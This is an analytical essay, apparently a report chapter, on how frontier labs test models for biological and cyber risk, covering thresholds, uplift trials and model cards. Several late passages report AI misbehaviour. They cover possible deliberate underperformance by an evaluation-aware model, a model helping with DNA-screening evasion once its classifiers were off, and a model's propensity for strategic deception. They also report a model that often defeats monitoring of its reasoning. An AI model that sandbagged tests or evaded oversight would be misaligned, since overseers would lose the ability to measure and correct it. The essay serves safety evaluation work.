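By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was publishing some of the cut-offs that Stein-Perlman had asked for. On 30 October it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. It differs in which questions it will answer and who may use it.

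OpenAI tested both models' knowledge of biological risk using questions it had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The indicative threshold for High was 80%. Each model answered every question 32 times, and OpenAI graded the answer it gave most often.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score if refusals do not count as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
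| Score if refusals count as correct | not given by Infobae | 85.0% |

The two models share the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, so the 15-point gap comes almost entirely from how often they refuse. If OpenAI had relied on Astra's 63.3% score, it could have concluded that the model was well short of the threshold. Even GPT-Rosalind-6 appears to fall just below 80% until OpenAI credits it for the questions it refused. The company does this to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding.

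The adjusted score is deliberately generous because it counts every refused question as correct. If a model still scored under 80%, refusals could not explain the low score. A score of 85% is weaker evidence about the model's ability, since it might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the thresholds for High on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm.

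With these figures, an outsider can follow the reasoning from score to verdict, which was impossible with o3. The choice of 80% remains open to question, because a cut-off is only as good as the link between the test and the harm. Someone who suspects that a model scoring 70% could already help a novice would want to know why OpenAI did not set the cut-off at 70%.

As a further safeguard, OpenAI restricts which organisations can use GPT-Rosalind-6. Each must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and control over who has access. A qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment. This is a reasonable way to let biologists use a model that refuses less, but the argument for safety now also depends on how well OpenAI judges its customers and how well they supervise their staff.

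On the same day, OpenAI corrected an outside test result in the card for GPT-6 Astra. The model had scored 61.6% on SecureBio's test of highly specialised biology with web search on, while the comparison models had worked without it. The corrected score was 59.2%. The change is small and affected no verdict, but 2.4 points is about as large as some differences between successive models that readers take as signs of progress.

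### GPT-6.2 and the tests for Critical

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both models High in biology but not Critical, and divided its biology evidence into tests for High, tests for Critical, and additional "informational" assessments.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in biology in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a known or new threat without human help. A test of the model's ability to answer a novice's questions doesn't show whether it can do either.

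The new Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical. Taken at face value, these results mean that biological ability barely changed in the two and a half months between the releases. OpenAI and outside groups also tried several newer kinds of test, which were closer to the definition of Critical than a knowledge quiz is.

OpenAI labels Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench "exploratory" in passages that Turner quotes. Bio-Probe is the hypothesis-prediction test based on 21 unpublished results. A model that does well on it could help researchers choose which ideas to pursue, but 21 results are too few to measure this ability precisely. If OpenAI marked each prediction right or wrong and a model got 15 of 21, it would score 71%, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

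EUREKA-Bench tests a model's ability to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. It needs both grades because a model could predict accurately with a standard technique, or invent an original method that doesn't work. OpenAI runs the test because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The test partly addresses the problem of unforeseen routes to harm, but many steps separate a better protein model from a new weapon, and a good score would be difficult to interpret.

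Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested how much of a laboratory project Astra could carry out alone in simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, operating the instruments and recovering from its own mistakes without further guidance. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. Sequitur found large improvements over earlier models, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and simulated samples may behave more predictably than real ones. This test comes closest to the part of the Critical definition that concerns work without human help. However, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on the test, so even a very strong result would not have automatically triggered any action.

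OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas from a version of Astra without safeguards. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is the most direct evidence that Turner quotes for a verdict below Critical. But OpenAI had asked the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about the Critical threshold, which concerns what an expert could do with the model, because an expert would bring detailed ideas and keep pushing.

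### How far the outside results agree

SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release and delivered its final report four days before launch. An early version of the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. The new model also improved modestly on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on the specialised test whose result OpenAI had corrected in October.

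Scores for longer tasks were mixed as well. SecureBio had the model rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that described them. The model scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, and in some cases did better than the published tool. On a test of whether a model could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it scored 69.8%, slightly less than its predecessor's 72.8%. Both figures come from versions with the biological safeguards removed.

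SecureBio's results support OpenAI's finding of little overall change, while Sequitur's point to a large gain. The two groups may have measured different things, since GPT-6.2 Astra could have become much better at long laboratory projects without learning much more virology. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives some support to this reading. It calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on scientific work in a computer terminal. These claims are compatible with OpenAI's report that the model is poor at inventing biological threats, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests of extended work than to knowledge scores that have hardly moved.

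A more worrying possibility is that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Deliberate underperformance could explain why the model did slightly worse on dangerous biology despite improving elsewhere, and it could still happen with the safeguards removed. The scores alone can't distinguish it from ordinary variation or a real loss of knowledge, but brief extra training on similar tasks might.

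OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers around it as a second layer of protection. SecureBio's most consequential finding was that the first version of Astra it tested with the classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test. Earlier models had refused every request under the same condition. In some cases Astra replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping, which could still have taught a user a method that worked on the original. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the task throughout.

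The classifiers would thus have blocked an ordinary user even if nobody had noticed the fault. But someone who got past them, or whom OpenAI had approved to use the model without them, would have faced almost no further safeguards. OpenAI's tests for High or Critical would not have revealed this, because they measure the model's abilities, which had hardly changed.

OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. It is developing four scenarios to work out what the threats would look like and which safeguards they would require.

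## Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the measurement of uplift

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. In the models' joint system card, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, and concluded that the less capable Sonnet 4 had not. Both conclusions drew on a trial of how much each model helped people plan to acquire such a weapon.

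### The ASL-3 threshold and its safeguards

At the time, Anthropic called this threshold ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and it has since reworded it. A model reached ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As in OpenAI's framework, only help beyond what existing tools offered counted, but Anthropic's baseline was the tools of 2023 instead of those of 2021. The next level, ASL-4, covered help for state weapons programmes, and Anthropic judged that both models fell well short of it.

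ASL-3 was also the name of a set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic ran classifiers on requests and answers in real time to limit such misuse, and tightened its security to protect the weights. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes a limit on outbound network traffic, intended to stop a thief from copying out all the weights.

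Sonnet 4 kept the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, which are mainly usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, and channels for reporting problems. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that overcome a model's refusals) work on most models that lack classifiers like those on Opus 4. The case for releasing Sonnet 4 with these safeguards therefore depended almost entirely on the model being unable to help an attacker much. If Anthropic was wrong to clear it, an attacker could have used it with little to stop them, whereas wrongly suspecting Opus 4 would have meant needlessly blocking some biologists' harmless questions.

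### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors and put them in groups of eight to ten. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte staff graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

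The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4 (the rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52). Every participant made at least one critical error, so even the plans written with Opus 4 would probably have failed. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors than the control group.

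Anthropic had derived two thresholds for uplift from its analysis of the threat. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, but Anthropic considered this too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

That caution was justified, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's average. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have produced an uplift of 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

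The error margins allow a rough calculation of how uncertain the ratio is. Suppose that each ± is a 95% margin. If the two groups' average scores are *m*₁ and *m*₀, with margins *e*₁ and *e*₀, the margin on the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

√((*e*₁/*m*₁)² + (*e*₀/*m*₀)²)

For Opus 4 this is √((13/63)² + (13/25)²), or about 0.56. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the range is 2.53 ÷ 1.75 to 2.53 × 1.75, or 1.4 to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because 13 points is about half of its score but only about a fifth of the Opus group's. Adding people to the control group would therefore have narrowed the range most.

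However, Anthropic did not define the ± in the card. It could also be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed, or a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the group's average. Assuming nine people per group, the approximate 95% ranges under each reading are as follows.

| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (reported 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (reported 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
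| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8 under all three interpretations of the ±, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that it could not rule out the ability. The range for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8 only if the ± is a standard deviation. Under the other two interpretations, the trial alone could not have shown that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

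Grading is another source of error. The blog post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gives that model's uplift as about 2.1, but the model scored 1.53 under the rubric that Deloitte had updated by the time of Claude 4. This drop is more than three times the difference between the model's new score and Sonnet 4's 1.70. If a new rubric can move a model's score by half a point, a fixed limit of 2.8 means little.

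### Whether the tests cleared Sonnet 4

Anthropic also relied on tests of the models themselves. The main ones with a stated level were these, shown with the planning trial.

| Test | Anthropic's level | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
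| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level or better on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level or better on all four | Three of four | Close on three, far below on one |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4.

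Stein-Perlman, who had faulted OpenAI for not explaining its verdict on o3, made the same complaint about Sonnet 4. He wrote that Anthropic had published many scores and levels but mostly hadn't explained what the levels meant or which tests decided the verdict. He called the levels for the planning trial and the 33 questions absurd.

In the planning trial, no score could have reached the upper level, an uplift of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Participants could have exceeded the lower level, but only by averaging more than 70%.

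Anthropic argues that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence. A model that multiplies plan scores by 2.8 probably increases the chance of a successful attack by a smaller factor. Anthropic therefore considered it conservative to set a limit for written plans similar to the one it would use for real-world uplift. This is a reasonable argument for the lower level if the analysis behind the 2.8 figure is sound, but the card doesn't show how Anthropic derived it.

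The level for the 33 questions is harder to defend. A model as accurate as the experts would outscore them on roughly half the questions, and both models did so on 17 of 33. Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern". But the threat is a novice who gains expert knowledge, and a novice with a model that matches experts may already have it. Anthropic also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand, so the test is weak evidence either way.

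Stein-Perlman also objected to Anthropic's repeated point that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, because being weaker does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous abilities. The comparison would be reassuring if Opus 4 were known to be right at the threshold. But Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed it, according to a statement quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The threshold could be above Opus 4, between the two models, or below both.

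The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more useful because Anthropic had already placed that model below ASL-3. If Sonnet 4 is only slightly better, it probably belongs below ASL-3 too. But a developer that compares each model only with the last can cross a threshold in several small steps without noticing. Anthropic called this a "frog-boiling effect" in the same card, when it explained why it gave little weight to a test of creative biology.

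Sonnet 4's virology scores were also less clear than the verdict suggests. Under Anthropic's rule, only a score below 50% ruled the ability out, and a score between 50% and 80% called for further evaluation. Both of Sonnet 4's scores fell in that middle range, but Anthropic summarised them by writing that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". The planning trial and Deloitte's questioning could count as the further evaluation, but Anthropic acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. It planned more testing and did not expect the verdict to change.

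When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it considered its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous ability. In the Claude 4 system card, it used the test again, with a threshold for concern, and didn't mention the earlier judgement, an omission Stein-Perlman noticed. Anthropic ran the test this time without search or bioinformatics tools, which may have made it harder, but it didn't give that as a reason for reusing it.

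In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that another test, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, was saturated, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the expert average of 22.1%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the same questions as an exception among largely saturated tests, since models were still far from a perfect score. Both descriptions are fair, because the test can still measure progress but can no longer show that a model knows less than an expert.

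Outsiders could raise most of these objections only because Anthropic had published so much. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's biology reporting as highly detailed, with more than ten tests. The institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and credits only Anthropic with a trial on people.

By February 2026 Anthropic was instead reserving the expensive trial for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 safeguards. It applied those safeguards to any model that automated tests suggested was about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. Its table of evidence now listed 2.8 as the "ASL-3 threshold" for uplift and gave only one level, 80%, for the virology tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, another model under ASL-2, had scored 76% on the first task, near the top of the middle zone under the 2025 rule. Sonnet 4 also remained under ASL-2, with the same uplift of 1.70.

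### From written plans to laboratory work

A good plan helps an attacker only if someone can carry it out. Anthropic first tried to study whether Claude helps with this practical work in 2024, when eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift, but the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left Claude little room to help. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

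It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, which funded the study jointly with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this study, the 153-person randomised trial mentioned earlier. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

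The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the novices to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. The language-model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3, three of the models with disputed verdicts.

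Participants had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. The main measure of success was finishing all three.

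Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but a subgroup result on one of several tasks is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

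Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that access helps at all at about 85%. They designed this analysis after the trial, so later studies should test the estimate.

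The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in DNA assembly. In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the exception. Participants with a model requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

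### How far the laboratory result reaches

The 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial compares marks for a document, while the laboratory trial's 1.42 compares chances of completing a physical task. A plan with a fatal error can still earn 63% of the marks, but a virus sample with one counts as a failure. The drop from a 153% gain to a 42% gain therefore does not show that nearly three-quarters of the gain disappears in the laboratory. The two trials do suggest that a large gain in written planning need not bring a large gain in laboratory work, as Anthropic had argued when it called written trials weak proxies.

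The upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's level of 2.8, but it applies to a single task. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by 1.42³, or about 2.9. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, because help with one task does little good if nearly everyone fails the next one. A later model that solved the DNA problem could therefore increase the final success rate much more than its improvement on that one task would suggest.

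The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

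The null result is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. It also makes Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 look more reasonable than the written tests alone did. But the evidence from the smaller steps suggests that the models gave some help, and the null result doesn't rule that out.

Real attackers would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants, but they could also take longer than eight weeks and become better at using models. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

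The result is even weaker evidence about later models. When it was published in February 2026, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used. Anthropic reported that this model beat the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench, including the two on handling DNA sequences and planning their assembly. The 2025 models had given participants poor help with similar tasks. The trial showed that higher scores on such questions may not carry over to the laboratory, but they do weaken the reason to expect the same failure again.

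Anthropic did not repeat the novice planning trial with Opus 4.6, but it did report a newer trial, aimed at ASL-4, in which PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule the ability out. Counting critical failures avoids the problem of dividing by a small control group's score. But the experts only wrote protocols, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether 1.8 critical failures would be enough to stop them.

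## Google's Gemini reports and the alert threshold

Sonnet 4's two virology scores fell between the level that ruled out dangerous ability and the level that ruled it in, and Anthropic had no separate verdict for scores in that range. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has one in its safety framework, which lets the company announce that a model is close enough to a capability threshold to need more study without declaring that the model has crossed it.

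### An early warning below the threshold

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1, for example, if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale." Google sets an alert threshold below each level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), this threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next risk assessment.

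How far below the level Google should set an alert therefore depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose the danger begins at a test score of 90% and scores rise by up to 20 points between assessments. With an alert at 70%, a model that scores 69% could reach at most 89% by the next assessment. With an alert at 80%, a model could score 79% without triggering the alert and then pass 90% before the next assessment. In practice nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to the danger, so Google has to estimate that as well.

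After an alert, Google's experts examine the evidence and decide whether the model has reached the level itself. If they cannot rule this out, Google classifies the model at that level and applies the corresponding safeguards. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind based most response plans on tighter security for the model's weights and on training, filters and monitoring against misuse.

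Readers learn more from a verdict of "alert reached, level not reached" than from OpenAI's "below" for GPT-5.6, because it shows that the model has moved closer to the level. But the verdict doesn't change again until the model reaches the level, so a model that has just passed the alert gets the same verdict as one that has almost reached the level.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. Google had also not answered direct questions about whether it had given the model to British or American government testers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would bring a car or a plane to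 market and look into its safety later.

Google published a six-page model card in mid-April. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the card's safety information "meager". In the May update, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that it publishes one detailed report per model family, after general availability. General availability came in June, so people could use the model for nearly three months before the full report was due.

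The delay mattered more than usual because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold, although Google confirmed that the model had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. An attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. There are reasons to wait, since a preview may change before the final release and a full report takes time to write, but Google could have published a one-line result for each level in March and left the details for later.

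In biology, Google judged that the model could not reliably take someone through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman's general complaint about unexplained verdicts applied here too. Google mainly gave results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison or a statement of what score would have changed its conclusion. A score means little without such a comparison. For example, 40% on SecureBio's virology questions looks weak, but it is nearly double the experts' average of about 22%.

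Google later explained that it treats multiple-choice tests only as rough signals. Its experts judge a model by weighing those tests together with open-ended questions and attempts to draw out dangerous help. This is sensible, but it means the scores Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro were not the evidence that mattered most.

### One attempt or several

Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google counted several attempts at each task.

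A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model fails completely in 85% of its runs, for a score of 0, and matches a human expert in the other 15%, for a score of 1. Its average score is 0.15. If it makes eight attempts and keeps the best, it scores 1 unless all eight fail, so its expected score is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

Real research tasks also give partial scores, and Google may have counted a different number of attempts. But the example shows that the gain depends on how much the runs vary, because a model that scored 0.15 every time would still score 0.15 after a thousand attempts.

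Scoring a model on its best attempt is fairer when the user can tell which attempt is best. An engineer who wants a faster program can run sixteen copies of a model, time the results and keep the quickest. Scoring a single attempt would understate what that engineer can get, but it is the better measure for laboratory work, where retries help much less.

Google followed this principle when it tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks in METR's RE-Bench. It allowed sixteen two-hour attempts, or 32 hours, per task. To reduce the effect of luck, it ran each task 24 times, drew many samples of sixteen runs, and took the best score in each sample. In one task, the model has no access to its scores and could not select its best run, so Google used the average instead.

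Gemini 3 Pro did better than the 2.5 models, roughly doubling their scores on two tasks, but Google placed its overall result "substantially below the alert threshold." If that result is comparable with the earlier 0.72, the threshold must be well above 0.72. Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This argument is sound for low scores but becomes weaker as models approach the human solutions, which is also when readers most need to know where the threshold is.

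### Gemini 3 Pro and a harder cyber test

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a separate report that month on the model's tests for dangerous capabilities. Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but none of the critical levels.

To judge cyber risk, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI could take over. Google used this analysis to build 50 challenges, twelve of them hard, each testing one difficult step of an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the hard challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. The eleven include two that it solved by an unintended shortcut, which Google's experts counted because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

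Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it made between 10 and 200 attempts depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. If Google gave the newer model more attempts, that could explain part of the rise from six to eleven solved challenges.

The scores also leave the alert threshold unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert, so if the threshold stayed the same, it was probably six or lower. Yet Google wrote that solving eleven "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which could mean that Google had moved the threshold to between seven and eleven in its revised framework.

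The old test was nearly saturated, with only one hard challenge left unsolved, so Google turned to thirteen new challenges that simulate whole attacks. In these, the model must find a target, break in, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google cited this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below Cyber Uplift Level 1.

The result is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because a criminal can do some stages and leave the rest to the model. Google says that partial automation can make sophisticated attacks cheaper. The older test, on which the model solved almost everything, measures the steps separately. An all-or-nothing score can also hide progress. If an attack has four stages and a model's chance of completing each rises from 20% to 50%, its chance of completing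 all four rises only from 0.2% to 6%. Outside testers gave some support to Google's verdict. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people on certain well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

### An alert that switched off

In August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the level itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. In November 2025, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

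The newer model did significantly better on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, and about the same on virology troubleshooting. But Google had revised its framework in September. It said its older method looked mainly at a model's ability in isolation, while the new one estimates how much additional harm would result in the real world.

The new method is closer to what the threshold is meant to measure, and Google had evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not help novices much. Outside testers found that it might save time for technically trained people but helped others little and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues later published, though its participants had used an older Gemini model. Still, anyone comparing the two verdicts would see that Google dropped an alert while test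 scores rose. Google could have prevented the confusion by also judging Gemini 3 Pro under the old rule. It kept the safeguards in place as a precaution, so the public lost no protection.

Google also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could evade oversight. The model passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own setting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had credited Google with reporting these tests in detail and making them public, but noted that they measure whether a model can deceive people, not whether it tends to. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in some limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and situational awareness,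 but that argument would not apply to a model that was better at them.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's next Pro model also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels to its framework. When a risk becomes significant but is still short of a critical level, Google responds with its own assessment and safeguards, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Unlike an alert, which is a warning from a test, a tracked level describes an ability that is already a concern. Google defined one such level for stealth and situational awareness.

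Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first limited access to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It released the model more widely about two weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's post on the model's safety by Dragan and Popa (2026), is dated 13 October. Google also published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report that month. By the time most people could use the model, far more information was available about it than there had been for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same stage.

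Google reported a significant step up in dangerous capabilities. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1, CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biology, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards Google has since added.

| Model | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
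|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert reached, level not reached | Level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached, level not reached | Alert reached; level at first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert reached, level not reached | Alert not reached, under the revised framework |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level, for biology |

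The wording for Argon is harder to interpret than the earlier verdicts. Google's framework has a designation for models that Google cannot rule out having reached a level, but "approaching" a level normally means being below it. Taken literally, the sentence is a weaker claim than the cyber alert for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google stated without hedging. Yet Google presented the finding as serious enough to require new safeguards. thezvi took the sentence to mean that Argon might have crossed important thresholds, and called Google's table of levels sloppy and confusing.

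For AI research, Google added an assessment of how its own staff work rather than relying only on a test like RE-Bench. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI research has not significantly sped up from end to end, but that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. A plain "not reached" would have left out this partial progress.

The finding on stealth removes much of the reassurance Google had offered about Gemini 3 Pro. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. It also recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and he found mixed evidence on whether this affects its results.

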